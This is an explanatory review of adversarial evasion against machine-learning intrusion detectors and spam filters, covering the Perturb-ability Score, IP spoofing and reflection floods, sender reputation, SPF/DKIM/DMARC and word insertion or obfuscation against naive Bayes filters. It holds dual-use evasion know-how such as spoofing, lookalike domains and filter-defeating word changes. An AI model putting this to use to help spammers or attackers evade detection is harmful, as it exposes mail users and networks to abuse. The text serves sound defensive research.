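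The sender can also change the starting value of the TTL counter. If it is too low, packets expire before they reach the target, but a higher value usually does no harm. The recorded TTL is the value left when the packet reaches the monitoring point.

### Features computed over many flows

Some features count recent connections instead of describing a single one. For example, UNSW-NB15 records, for each connection, how many of the last 100 connections had the same source address. Other features count connections with the same destination address, or with the same service and address. elShehaby and Matrawy regard such features as inaccessible to attackers unless the features correlate with forward features.

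That is too strict for attacks that open many connections, because the attacker can change its share of the connections by slowing down. Suppose a scanner makes 60 of every 100 connections on a network. If it slows down tenfold, it makes 6 connections in the time other machines make 40, and its share falls from 60% to about 13%.

The attacker still does not control the feature exactly, because its value depends on how busy the rest of the network is, which the attacker may not know. The scan also takes ten times as long. An attacker who needs only one connection cannot change the feature this way, since almost all the other connections in the window belong to other people.

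### The Perturb-ability Score

elShehaby and Matrawy turn judgements like these into a number between 0 and 1 for each flow feature. A score of 0 means that changing the feature is extremely hard without breaking something, and 1 means that the attacker can change it within the network's rules. The score combines five fields.

| Field | What it rates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *PS₁* | Role in making the connection work | 0 for protocol fields, critical identifiers such as addresses and port numbers, and attributes such as service and connection state; 1 for all others |
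| *PS₂* | Number of possible values, *v* | 1 if *v* is above 255; 0.5 + 0.5 × (*v* − 2) / 253 if *v* is between 2 and 255; 0 if *v* is 1 |
| *PS₃* | Number of highly correlated features, *c* | 0.5 + 0.5 / 2ᶜ |
| *PS₄* | Attacker's access | 1 for features that are neither backward nor computed over many flows. For those two kinds: 1 if highly correlated with a forward feature, 0.5 if correlated with several, 0 if correlated with none |
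| *PS₅* | Whether a change involves the whole flow | 0.5 for features such as means and standard deviations; 1 for all others |

The total is the geometric mean of the fields, which is the fifth root of their product:

*PS* = (*PS₁* × *PS₂* × *PS₃* × *PS₄* × *PS₅*)^(1/5)

elShehaby and Matrawy chose a geometric mean so that a single zero makes the total zero. A field of 0.5 makes a feature harder to change without ruling it out.

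The limit of 255 in *PS₂* comes from images, where each colour value of a pixel ranges from 0 to 255. A feature with more possible values than that gives the attacker as much freedom as a pixel. A yes-or-no feature allows only one change, and the classifier may already treat its current value as benign.

The formula for *PS₃* reflects the chance that correlated features need to move in compatible directions. For two correlated features, elShehaby and Matrawy put this chance at 50%, and they halve it for each additional one. They do not let *PS₃* fall below 0.5, because some attackers alter traffic blindly instead of calculating the best direction for each feature, and an attacker with exceptional knowledge of the detector might find a combination that works.

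The three cases below show how the fields combine. Both averages are forward features with more than 255 possible values.

| Feature | *PS₁* | *PS₂* | *PS₃* | *PS₄* | *PS₅* | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward average, no correlated features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.871 | High |
| Forward average, two correlated features | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.792 | Medium |
| Destination address | 0 | any | any | any | any | 0 | Low |

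In the second case, *PS₃* is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, the product is 0.3125, and its fifth root is 0.792. Features that score at least 0.87 are in the high class, and only those that score exactly 0 are in the low class. The fifth root of 0.5 is just over 0.87, so a feature stays in the high class if one field is 0.5 and the others are all 1.

elShehaby and Matrawy scored the features of UNSW-NB15 and of the corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the 2018 CIC-IDS dataset.

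| Class | UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 of 47 features (53%) | 38 of 88 features (43%) |
| Medium | 4 of 47 (9%) | 19 of 88 (22%) |
| High | 18 of 47 (38%) | 31 of 88 (35%) |

The low class includes the destination address and the service, the medium class includes the byte rate for the whole flow, and the high class includes the flow's duration and start time. There are enough low-scoring features that elShehaby and Matrawy could also train detectors on them alone.

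The paper was later published in the *Journal of Information Security and Applications*, according to the references of *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a follow-up from the same group.

### Published attacks and the features they move

To check the score, elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed eight papers by six research groups on attacks that alter traffic. They listed the features in the two datasets that each group's techniques could affect, then compared the lists with their own classes.

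The techniques overlap heavily. Han and colleagues change packet gaps and TTL values, add padding, and request connections that are already open. Hashemi and colleagues split packets, change their timing, and inject dummy packets with random lengths and flags. Yan and colleagues pad packets, repeat requests, and delay the client's transmissions. Homoliak and colleagues spread packets out, drop, duplicate or reorder them, and break up their contents. Apruzzese and colleagues use only padding. Vitorino and colleagues describe their changes in terms of flow attributes, including duration, packet rate, and average forward packet size.

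For UNSW-NB15, the mapping links changes in timing to the duration, the start and end times, the connection set-up times, and the client's packet gaps and bit rate. It links padding to the client's byte total, mean packet size and bit rate, and to the server's byte total and bit rate. Extra packets can affect the packet counts on both sides. The mapping includes server features because a client indirectly influences the server's replies.

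Most of the affected features have high scores, and some have medium scores. elShehaby and Matrawy call the features that recur most often "the usual suspects". These are mainly the lengths of forward packets, the time between them and the size of the data they carry.

The mapping is only modest evidence for the score. elShehaby and Matrawy compiled it from their own domain knowledge and their reading of the papers, without running all the attacks and measuring which features changed. They also designed the score, so the mapping was likely to agree with it to some extent. The mapping does show that the high class covers the techniques researchers use.

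### Where the score goes wrong

The limits of 2, 255 and 0.87 were chosen by hand, and elShehaby and Matrawy advise practitioners to adjust them to their own networks. Small adjustments can change a feature's class. For example, the forward average with no correlated features scores 0.8706, so raising the threshold from 0.87 to 0.88 would move it to the medium class.

Non-zero scores also fall in a narrow range. Apart from zeros, *PS₁* is always 1 and the other four fields are at least 0.5. The smallest non-zero product is therefore just above 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and its fifth root is about 0.57. No feature can score between 0 and about 0.57, and a score of 0.6 does not mean that a feature is 60% as easy to change as one that scores 1. The score works better for sorting features into classes than for measuring the effort needed to change them.

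Correlations have little effect on the score of a feature that is not an average. If such a feature describes the client's packets and has more than 255 possible values, *PS₃* is the only field below 1. *PS₃* is always above 0.5, so the score stays above 0.87 no matter how many correlated features there are. The flow's duration can therefore remain in the high class even though changing it also changes several other features, as the pause in the example showed.

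The penalty for averages also does not always match the work a sender must do. In one short flow, a single pause raised the mean gap from 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, as much as five smaller delays would have. Padding one packet in that flow raised the mean packet size by 31%. *PS₅* is 0.5 for these features in every flow, but a sender needs to alter many packets only when the flow is long or the target value is far from the current average.

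A deeper problem is that the score takes its correlations from a dataset. elShehaby and Matrawy use Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely two features follow a straight line across the recorded flows. The coefficient can miss a link that holds in every flow. For example, if three flows last 1, 2 and 3 seconds and carry 100, 400 and 300 bytes, their rates are 100, 200 and 100 bytes per second, and the correlation between duration and rate is zero. Yet doubling the duration of any of these flows without adding bytes would halve its rate.

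Two features can also be correlated even though an attacker cannot change one through the other. In a large TCP download, the client sends many acknowledgements because the server sends a lot of data, so the client's packet count and the server's byte total rise together across the dataset. Sending more acknowledgements would not make the file larger, but *PS₄* would treat the server's byte total as a feature the attacker could change through the packet count.

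This error can move a feature from one end of the scale to the other. Suppose the server's byte total has many possible values and is highly correlated with one forward feature and nothing else. *PS₃* is then 0.75 and *PS₄* is 1, which gives a score of 0.944. If the correlation were slightly too weak to count as high, *PS₄* and the whole score would be 0. The paper's text does not state how strong a correlation must be to count as high.

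Duplicate features also distort the score. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 includes both the mean size of forward packets and the average segment size in the forward direction, and the paper defines the two in almost the same words. If a forward average had no correlated features, adding an exact copy of it would lower its score from 0.871 to 0.822 and its class from high to medium, even though the attacker's work would stay the same.

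The rule for *PS₁* is too broad for some attacks. It covers port numbers in general, but a client can normally change its source port without affecting the attack. It also covers connection state, which a port scanner can influence by either completing a connection or breaking it off halfway, since both methods can reveal whether a port is open.

Each feature has a single score for all attacks, although the same change can hinder some attacks far more than others. For example, adding delay does little harm to a slow scan but ruins a flood, which depends on sending packets quickly. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial changes lowered F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, by up to 78% for reconnaissance such as scanning, and by as little as 0.04% for other attack classes. Differences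 in how classifiers recognise the attacks may explain part of that gap, so it does not measure the effect of feature control alone.

The score also leaves out the classifier, so even a feature with a score of 1 is no use to an attacker if the classifier does not use it. In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) instead rank features by how important each one is to the classifier's verdict and how sensitive the verdict is to changes in it. They estimate importance with cooperative game theory, which divides a joint result among its contributors, and attribute successful evasion to features that are both important and sensitive.

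Attackers also have to guess which features the detector uses. elShehaby and Matrawy assume that the attacker knows none of the selected features, which makes linked features harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues assume partial knowledge, because anyone can study the freely available flow extractors and infer some of the features.

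## Why IP address and location are hard to change

An attacker with administrator rights on a machine can write any source address into the packets it sends. But a TCP connection works only if the sender receives the replies, so *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Problem-Space Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) gives addresses in TCP flows a perturb-ability score of zero.

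### How a false source address breaks a TCP connection

Suppose an attacker at 198.51.100.7 wants to appear to a server as 192.0.2.80. TCP opens each connection with a three-packet exchange called the handshake. The attacker sends the first packet, a connection request, with 192.0.2.80 as its source address. The server puts an unpredictable 32-bit number in the second packet and sends that packet to the source address, 192.0.2.80, so the attacker never sees it.

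The third packet has to acknowledge the server's number. The attacker can guess, but only one of 2³² values, about 4.3 billion, is correct. A million different guesses would have only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it. Meanwhile, if a machine exists at 192.0.2.80, it receives an answer to a request it never made and normally sends back a reset, which cancels the connection. If no machine exists there, the server repeats its answer a few times and then abandons the connection.

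A lucky guess would achieve little because the server's later replies also go to 192.0.2.80, so an attacker trying passwords would not learn which one worked. The deception is practical only for someone who can read packets on their way to the false address, for instance from the same local network.

Mail servers exchange messages over TCP, so the same limit applies to spam. After the handshake, the receiving server sends a greeting. The sending machine then identifies itself, names the sender and recipients, and waits for the server to accept before sending the message. The address that the receiving server records in its own "Received" line therefore belongs to a machine that took part in this two-way exchange.

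*Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (Ramachandran and Feamster, 2006) described a trick for hiding the connection used to send spam. A spammer obtained disposable dial-up addresses and sent packets over a much faster connection, with a dial-up address as the false source. Replies went to the dial-up line, which the spammer also controlled, and were passed back to the spamming machine to complete the handshake. The spammer therefore still needed a real address at which to receive replies.

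### Attacks that need no reply

UDP has no handshake, so a server accepts the first packet without checking that the sender can receive a reply. An attacker who only needs to use up the victim's bandwidth can therefore send a flood of packets with false source addresses. False addresses also work in a SYN flood, which repeatedly sends the first packet of the TCP handshake and leaves the server waiting for connections that never open.

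In a reflection attack, the attacker sends requests to many third-party servers and gives the victim's address as the source. The servers then send the victim their replies, which are often much larger than the requests. *OSAVRoute* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the network-monitoring company NETSCOUT of 3.8 million amplification attacks in the second half of 2024.

Some features that attackers normally can't change become easy to change in a flood with false source addresses. An attacker who writes a new source address into every packet can keep UNSW-NB15's count of recent connections from the same source close to 1. The count of connections to the same destination still rises, because the packets have to reach the victim.

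Networks can stop such packets with source address validation, which discards outgoing packets whose source address does not belong to the sending network. CAIDA, a research group at the University of California San Diego, measures how many networks do this. Volunteers run its program *Spoofer*, which sends UDP packets with false source addresses to CAIDA's servers, and CAIDA records which ones arrive.

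CAIDA groups the results by autonomous system (AS), a network or set of networks run by one operator and identified by its own number in internet routing. It also separates tests run from behind network address translation (NAT), in which a home or office router rewrites the source address of every outgoing packet. Such a router can block a false address even if the provider does not. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about half of the more than 2,000 ASes tested in 2024 had tests from public addresses.

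In the latest yearly figures from CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, 202 (26%) of the 777 ASes tested on IPv4 without NAT let out at least some packets with false source addresses. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues found that at least a quarter of tested ASes did not filter such packets in the year to August 2019, so the share has apparently changed little.

The OSAVRoute measurements give a much higher figure. Wang and colleagues tested 3,310 ASes in March and April 2025 and found no outbound validation in 84.2% of them. They used misconfigured devices rather than volunteers. These devices redirect a packet to a new destination but leave its source address unchanged, so they send out packets whose source addresses lie outside their own network. The researchers traced how far these packets got.

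The two samples hardly overlap, since CAIDA had not measured 95.3% of the ASes in the OSAVRoute data. Neither is a random sample of the internet. CAIDA's sample depends on where volunteers run its program. OSAVRoute can test only networks that contain a misconfigured device, and these networks may be less carefully run than others. The true share is uncertain, but both results show that attackers can send false addresses from many networks.

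Validation can also leave some room for forgery. Wang and colleagues found that, among networks that filter, the filter most often checked only that an address fell within the sender's block of 256 to 1,024 addresses. A sender in such a network can use a neighbour's address, which may get past a list of individual addresses. But the neighbour belongs to the same AS and is usually in or near the same place, so a feature based on AS or location will change little.

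### Destination, location and round-trip time

Once an attacker chooses a target, the destination address is fixed unless the victim has several. Anything a detector looks up from that address is also fixed. For example, elShehaby and Matrawy replaced the destination address with its region before training their classifiers, and an attacker cannot move the victim to another region.

Detectors do not normally measure where a sender is. They look up its address in a database that matches blocks of addresses with estimated locations. In 2009, Hao, Syed and colleagues, in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, used this method to calculate the distance between the sender and recipient of an email. They took both locations from MaxMind's GeoIP database and treated the earth as a perfect sphere. The distance is then

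*d* = *R* × arccos(sin *φ₁* sin *φ₂* + cos *φ₁* cos *φ₂* cos(*λ₁* − *λ₂*))

where *φ* stands for latitude, *λ* for longitude, and *R* for the earth's radius, about 3,959 miles. For a sender in Warsaw and a recipient in Chicago, the formula gives about 4,700 miles. The sender cannot reduce this figure by editing the message or its timing. If the sender instead uses a machine in Cleveland, the distance drops to about 300 miles in one step.

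Geolocation databases place some addresses far from their real locations. To benefit from such an error, an attacker would first have to obtain an address with a suitably wrong entry, which again means sending from a different address.

Round-trip time depends on physical distance, the route the packets take and how busy the network is. Light in optical fibre travels about 124,000 miles per second, so a round trip of 9,400 miles between Warsaw and Chicago takes at least 76 milliseconds. Actual times are higher because real routes are longer than the straight line and routers add delays, but no change to the traffic can bring the time below this minimum.

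Relaying the connection through the machine in Cleveland would reduce the round-trip time the server measures during the handshake, because the relay completes the handshake. But if the attacker types each command in Warsaw, the later responses still have to cross the Atlantic, and a detector that compares the two delays could notice the difference. The attacker can avoid this extra delay by running the attack software on the machine in Cleveland.

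In earlier work, Beverly and Sollins classified mail senders by round-trip time and other properties of their TCP connections. Hao and colleagues object that this approach requires a slower classifier and that the mail server has to accept each message before it can measure the features. The location lookup needs only the first packet.

### Sending from another machine

Attackers who need replies can use another machine's address by renting a server, sending their traffic through a proxy that forwards it under its own address, or using computers they have infected. Residential proxy services sell connections through devices in people's homes, sometimes without the owners' knowledge. To the receiving server, this traffic appears to come from an ordinary customer of an internet provider.

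An attacker who switches to a new machine changes several features at once. The machine's address determines its AS and its recorded location, and its physical position limits the round-trip time. In the data of Hao and colleagues, the AS number of a sender carried 8.68 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the sender's distance to the recipient removed 5.2 of them. An attacker therefore has to pick from the combinations of values that the available machines offer.

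The cost models described earlier charged for each feature separately, so they need an adjustment. Let *p*(*a*) be the price of machine *a*, and *c*(*a*) the lowest cost of the other changes needed to evade the detector from that machine. The minimal cost is then the smallest value of

*p*(*a*) + *c*(*a*)

over all the machines the attacker can get. If no set of other changes is enough from a given machine, *c*(*a*) is infinite.

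In the earlier example, the attacker had to remove a margin of 1.5, and changing the first two features could remove at most 1.1. The location score had a weight of 1.2 and a value of 1.0. When the attacker could buy any fraction of a change in location, evasion cost about 5.5. Suppose instead that only two other machines are available, one with a location score of 0.8 for a price of 2 and one with a score of 0.1 for a price of 9. The cheaper machine removes only 0.24, so even with the other two features the attacker can remove only 1.34 of the required 1.5, and evasion fails. The more expensive machine removes 1.08. Cutting the first feature by 0.525 removes the remaining 0.42 at a cost of about 0.5. Evasion now costs about 9.5 in total, so an attacker who expects to gain 6 would no longer attempt it.

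Spammers already had plenty of new IP addresses to send from twenty years ago. Ramachandran and Feamster registered a domain with no legitimate users and collected all mail sent to it for 17 months from August 2004. They received over 10 million spam messages from about 1.2 million IP addresses, and about 85% of them sent fewer than 10 messages each.

They also obtained a list of 117,268 machines infected with Bobax, a worm that turned computers into mail relays, and found 4,693 of them among their senders. More than 65% of these machines appeared only once, and 99% sent fewer than 100 messages over the whole period. A filter that waited for several messages from one address before judging it would have missed much of this mail.

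Blacklists, which record the addresses of known spammers, did better than this suggests because other domains had often received spam from the same machines. About 80% of the messages came from addresses that were on at least one of eight lists at the time of delivery. However, the most inclusive list covered only about half of the spam, and some of the more aggressive lists were known to block many legitimate senders.

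A small group of spammers used hijacked address blocks. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and some networks briefly announced blocks that belonged to others. Spam arrived from addresses scattered across a hijacked block, and then the route disappeared. Three of the most persistent cases involved blocks of about 16.8 million addresses each. Half of the spam sent over short-lived routes came from addresses on none of the eight lists, compared with about 20% of all spam.

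Hijacking was much less common than infected machines. Only about 1% of the spam came over routes that lasted less than a day, although the share reached 10% at times. Some of those routes may have been short-lived for innocent reasons. Hijacking gives an attacker many addresses to choose from, but it requires access to internet routing and creates a new route announcement that a filter can treat as suspicious.

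Although individual addresses changed constantly, the networks behind them changed much less. Two ASes sent more than 10% of the spam, and 20 ASes sent 36%. Most ASes that sent large amounts of legitimate mail were different ones. Ramachandran and Feamster concluded that filters should look at the sender's network as well as the individual address. Their evidence comes from a single spam domain and one day of legitimate mail at a different provider, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

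### SNARE

Hao and colleagues built on this idea with SNARE, a system that classified email senders without reading their messages. They used 14 days of query logs from McAfee's commercial reputation service in October and November 2007. The server handled queries about roughly 25 million messages a day, from over 1.3 million addresses.

SNARE could calculate five of its features when the first packet of a connection arrived, with the help of stored data and a quick probe of the sender:

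- the AS number
- the distance between sender and recipient
- how close the sender's address was, numerically, to the 20 nearest addresses that had also sent mail
- the ratio of spam to legitimate mail at that hour in the sender's time zone
- which of four ports commonly open on mail servers were open on the sending machine

Two more features, the number of recipients and the length of the message, came from the message itself. The last six were averages and standard deviations of distance, recipient count and length over the previous 24 hours.

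Some of these features separated spam from legitimate mail quite well even before training. About 90% of the legitimate messages travelled 2,500 miles or less, compared with 28% of the spam. Of the spamming addresses, 90% had none of the four ports open, compared with 55% of the legitimate ones. The port figures are weaker evidence, because the researchers probed the machines about a year after those machines sent the mail.

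The classifier, RuleFit, computes a weighted sum of simple rules taken from decision trees. Hao and colleagues trained it on three days of mail, tested it on the next day, and repeated this for ten test days. They set the threshold so that SNARE caught 70% of spam, a rate comparable to that of blacklists at the time, and measured how much legitimate mail it flagged.

| Features used | False positive rate at 70% detection |
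|---|---|
| AS number alone | 0.76% |
| Five first-packet features | 0.44% |
| First-packet and message features | 0.29% |
| All 13 features | 0.20% |
| All 13 features, with 50 ASes exempt from filtering | 0.14% |
| All 13 features, only addresses absent from the training data | 5.2% |

To catch 70% of spam from new addresses, SNARE had to flag 52 of every 1,000 legitimate messages from new addresses, compared with 2 of every 1,000 across all senders. A spammer who keeps moving to new machines therefore forces the defender to flag more legitimate mail or miss more spam. The new senders in this test had not chosen their machines to evade SNARE, so a deliberate attacker might have evaded it more often.

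Exempting 50 ASes reduced false positives but let through the roughly 11% of spam that came from them. An attacker who knew the list could look for machines in those ASes. The defender would have to keep changing the list, since the ASes with the most false positives varied from day to day.

The labels also limit what the figures can show. Hao and colleagues took them from McAfee's existing reputation scores and used only the messages that McAfee had classified with certainty, which left out the difficult cases. If McAfee's scores already reflected the sender's network, SNARE may also have had an advantage in reproducing them.

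Hao and colleagues considered how a spammer might change each of SNARE's features, but they did not simulate an attack. They regarded the AS number as hard to change, because infected machines cluster in certain networks and spammers cannot easily move them. A spammer could make the surrounding addresses look less crowded by sending to a given set of recipients from fewer machines in each block. Opening the mail ports requires administrator rights on the infected machine.

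A spammer could reduce the distance between sender and recipient by having each infected machine send only to people nearby, but the machines could then no longer all target one region. To match the daily pattern of legitimate mail, the spammer would have to send less in the afternoon and evening, when many infected machines are switched on. Randomising message lengths or listing fewer recipients would be easier. The overall argument is that a spammer could change any one feature, but changing all of them would make the network of machines less useful.

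### Address reputation today

Mail servers still check the connecting address against blacklists, and many can do so before they accept the message. Common filters such as SpamAssassin and Rspamd also run other tests and add up the points from each, so a bad address may not be enough on its own to reject a message. Like the location score in the worked example, address reputation helps most when the spammer cannot offset a bad address by doing better on the other tests.

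Some operators also block mail from whole countries, which a spammer can avoid by sending through a machine or VPN in another country. Many mail servers refuse mail from IP addresses that internet providers assign temporarily to home users, so a residential proxy that makes a login attempt look ordinary may be a poor choice for sending mail. How much a new address helps depends on what the detector treats as normal for that kind of traffic.

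A blacklist also limits how long a spammer can use an address, because sending spam from a clean address is likely to get it listed. The spammer then has to buy or infect another machine, so sending more spam takes more machines. But blocking an address can also stop legitimate mail, because several people may share the address or use it one after another.

Large webmail providers are the hardest case for address reputation. Hao and colleagues reported that spammers had begun to use accounts at these providers, so spam and legitimate mail came from the same IP addresses. These spammers get a reputable address without controlling the machine, but they have to obtain accounts and get past the provider's checks on outgoing mail. The recipient's filter has to rely on other features, such as the content or whether the sending domain has authorised the server.

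### Which changes are possible

The table sorts changes to address and location features by whether an attacker can make them and still reach the target.

| Change | Class | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a TCP connection from an address whose replies the attacker cannot receive | Impossible in practice | The attacker does not see the number needed for the handshake |
| Make the round-trip time shorter than the distance allows | Impossible | Signals have a maximum speed |
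| Use a different source address, AS or location over TCP | Possible at a cost | The attacker needs another machine, a proxy or a hijacked block |
| Write a false source address in a one-way flood | Possible at a cost | The sending network must let the packets out |
| Make the round-trip time longer | Possible at a cost | Delays slow the attack |
| Reduce the number of nearby addresses that send mail | Possible at a cost | The spammer can use fewer machines in each block |
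| Open mail ports on an infected machine | Possible at a cost | The attacker needs administrator rights |
| Change the destination address or its region | Possible only by giving up the target | The traffic goes to someone else |
| Reduce the distance to recipients without changing machines | Possible only by giving up the target | Distant recipients no longer get the message |

Features in the middle of the table are much harder for some attackers to change than for others. An attacker who already controls thousands of infected machines in many networks can change the source address with almost no effort. The attacker in the port-scanning example has only one machine inside the victim's network. To scan from a different address, that attacker would have to break into another machine, and the attempt could trigger an alert.

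## Which parts of an email a spammer can change

A spammer needs only a text editor to reword a message, but needs another machine to send it from a different IP address. Some features of an email don't depend on its wording because they come from the server that receives it, the owners of internet domains, or other people who have received mail from the same sender.

| Part of the email | Who determines it | What a spammer can do |
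|---|---|---|
| Subject, body text, markup and images | The spammer | Change them freely, as long as the message still works |
| Links, phone numbers and reply addresses | The spammer | Replace them, but the reader usually needs a way to respond |
| Visible sender name and address | The spammer | Write anything, although the address may fail authentication |
| Older "Received" lines | Earlier servers, or the spammer | Add false ones before sending |
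| Newest "Received" line and authentication results | The receiving server | Influence them only by sending from another machine or domain |
| Records that authorise senders for a domain | The domain's owner | Publish them for domains the spammer owns |
| Complaints, replies and other past reactions | Recipients | Influence them through the choice of recipients and wording |

Spammers only partly control the links in an email. They choose where a link leads, but a filter can check the linked domain's age and whether it has appeared in earlier spam. A spammer can escape a domain's bad history by registering a new one, but the new domain won't have a good history yet.

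Spammers have less control over how recipients react. When people report a message as spam, their email provider can count the complaints against the sender's later mail. A spammer can open accounts with the provider and mark the messages as legitimate, but would need many accounts to outweigh the complaints from a large mailing. Complaints also arrive late, so they do little to stop the first messages from a new sender.

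### Authenticating the sender's domain

An email has two sender addresses. The sending machine gives the first, MAIL FROM, to the receiving server before the message itself, and most readers never see it. The second is in the "From" line that mail programs display. A spammer can write any address in either place. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, notes that existing mail protocols do not restrict which domain a machine puts in MAIL FROM.

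SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the machines that may send mail in its name. The list is stored in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory of domains. The receiving server finds the list for the MAIL FROM domain and checks whether it includes the connecting machine's address. A spammer cannot normally fake that address over TCP, so they cannot pass the check for someone else's domain by editing the message. But SPF does not check the "From" line that the reader sees.

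In DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server digitally signs the body and some of the headers with a secret key, and names the domain that the key belongs to. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and verifies the signature. A spammer without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for the domain. But the signing domain can differ from the one in the "From" line, so a valid signature does not prove that the visible address is genuine.

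DMARC closes this gap. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can also publish a preference for what receivers should do with messages that fail, such as rejecting them or putting them in the spam folder. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)'s *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* leaves the final decision about each message to the receiver. The IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, made DMARC a Proposed Standard in May 2026.

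Suppose a spammer owns offers.example, has set up SPF and DKIM correctly for it, and wants to send mail that appears to come from bank.example.

| MAIL FROM domain | Visible "From" domain | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offers.example | offers.example | Pass | Pass for offers.example | Pass |
| bank.example | bank.example | Fail | No valid signature for bank.example | Fail |
| offers.example | bank.example | Pass for offers.example | Pass for offers.example | Fail, because neither result matches bank.example |

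A spammer can control a feature that records only whether DMARC passed, by buying a domain and authenticating its mail. The spammer normally cannot control whether a message passes as bank.example. If a classifier has learned that authenticated mail is usually legitimate, a pass can help a spammer in the same way as a good word. Authentication is more useful when the filter also considers the history of the domain that passed.

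Spammers can get around the limit in several ways. A spammer who breaks into a bank employee's mail account can send messages through the bank's own servers, and they will pass authentication. If the domain's owner has not published a DMARC record, the receiver has no DMARC result to use. The spammer can also register a similar domain, such as bank-alerts.example, or write "Example Bank" as the sender's name next to an address at offers.example. Messages that use either trick can still pass DMARC, because it checks the domain but not whether the sender's name is accurate.

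Legitimate mail sometimes fails SPF and DKIM checks too. When a server forwards a message, its address may not be on the original domain's SPF list. A mailing list that adds a footer can invalidate the DKIM signature. A filter that treated every failure as proof of spam would lose some legitimate mail. Large providers can push senders to set up authentication properly. Misle (2026) mentions in *DMARCbis is now an IETF Proposed Standard* that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft have set requirements for bulk senders.

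### Changing words from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0

In a bag-of-words filter, inserting a good word changes that word's feature from 0 to 1, and obfuscating a bad word changes its feature from 1 to 0. To see how each change affects a naive Bayes filter, suppose its vocabulary has four words and half of all incoming mail is spam. The odds that an email is spam are then 1 to 1 before the filter looks at any words.

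The filter compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. "Prize" occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, so its presence multiplies the odds of spam by 0.20 / 0.01 = 20. Its absence multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.808.

| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Factor if present | Factor if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.808 |
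| claim | 15% | 3% | 5 | 0.876 |
| meeting | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 1.225 |
| attached | 3% | 15% | 0.2 | 1.141 |

A message with "prize" and "claim" but neither of the other words has odds of being spam of 20 × 5 × 1.225 × 1.141, or about 140 to 1. If the filter flags messages with odds above 10 to 1, it sends this one to the spam folder. The spammer could try several changes.

| Change | Feature vector (prize, claim, meeting, attached) | Odds of spam | Verdict |
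|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 140 to 1 | Spam |
| Insert "meeting" | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 11.4 to 1 | Spam |
| Insert "meeting" and "attached" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 to 1 | Legitimate |
| Disguise "claim" | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 24.5 to 1 | Spam |
| Disguise "prize" | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 5.6 to 1 | Legitimate |

Inserting good words gets this message past the filter even though both suspicious words stay in it. It takes two such words, but disguising "prize" is enough by itself because that word contributes so much to the odds. The filter is called naive because it treats words as independent within each class of mail, so changing one word multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever else the message contains.

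Disguising a word can also create a new feature. If the spammer writes "pr1ze", the filter at first has no data on that string and ignores it. After retraining, the filter may learn that "pr1ze" occurs in 2% of spam and only 0.01% of legitimate mail. The string then multiplies the odds of spam by 200, which makes it much stronger evidence than the original word. The message with "pr1ze" and "claim" now has odds of more than 1,100 to 1.

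Some filters also count repetitions. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), SpamBayes and DSPAM ignored repeated words within a message, but POPFile counted every occurrence. The article shows how spammers could exploit this to get messages delivered. If the filter in the example applied the factor of 0.1 each time it found "meeting", a second copy of the word would lower the odds from 11.4 to about 1.1, and the spammer would no longer need a second good word.

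### From an edited vector to a usable email

Adding a word to an email directly changes that word's feature, and there are no related means or rates to keep consistent. Biggio and colleagues could therefore edit feature vectors instead of rewriting thousands of emails. Their simulated attacker knows every weight in a linear filter and can change up to a fixed number of words in each spam message. The attacker goes through the words in order of absolute weight, largest first, and disguises or inserts each one that would lower the score until it reaches the limit.

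Biggio and colleagues trained filters on the first 10,000 messages of the TREC 2007 corpus, then altered the spam in the next 10,000 to evade them. They tried two kinds of linear classifier, each with four vocabulary sizes. Without an attack, all eight filters performed similarly. After 30 to 50 word changes, depending on the filter, every spam message got through, even with thresholds that would have flagged up to 10% of legitimate mail.

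The result is a worst case because real spammers rarely know a filter's weights, and because every word in the simulation is equally easy to disguise. The words with the largest positive weights may include the product's name or part of the link, which the spammer needs in the message.

To work, a spam message normally has to persuade the reader and offer a way to respond. In most spam, the spammer can therefore replace the link or phone number but cannot leave it out. One exception is a message promoting a cheap share, which can work without a link or contact details because the reader can buy the share through any broker.

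Adding one word to a real message can also change other features. To use "attached" naturally, a spammer might write "please see the attached report", which also adds "please" and "report" to the vector. The extra text may also change features such as message length, which SNARE used. Pierazzi and colleagues describe such side-effect features, though a spammer can predict them more easily than someone who alters network traffic can.

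Obfuscation works only if the reader can still understand the word. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports on a talk by John Graham-Cumming, the author of POPFile, who pointed out that most readers recognise "V1agra" or "V i a g r a" although a simple word filter may not. But such spellings also look suspicious to readers, which may matter much more for a message that imitates a bank than for an advertisement.

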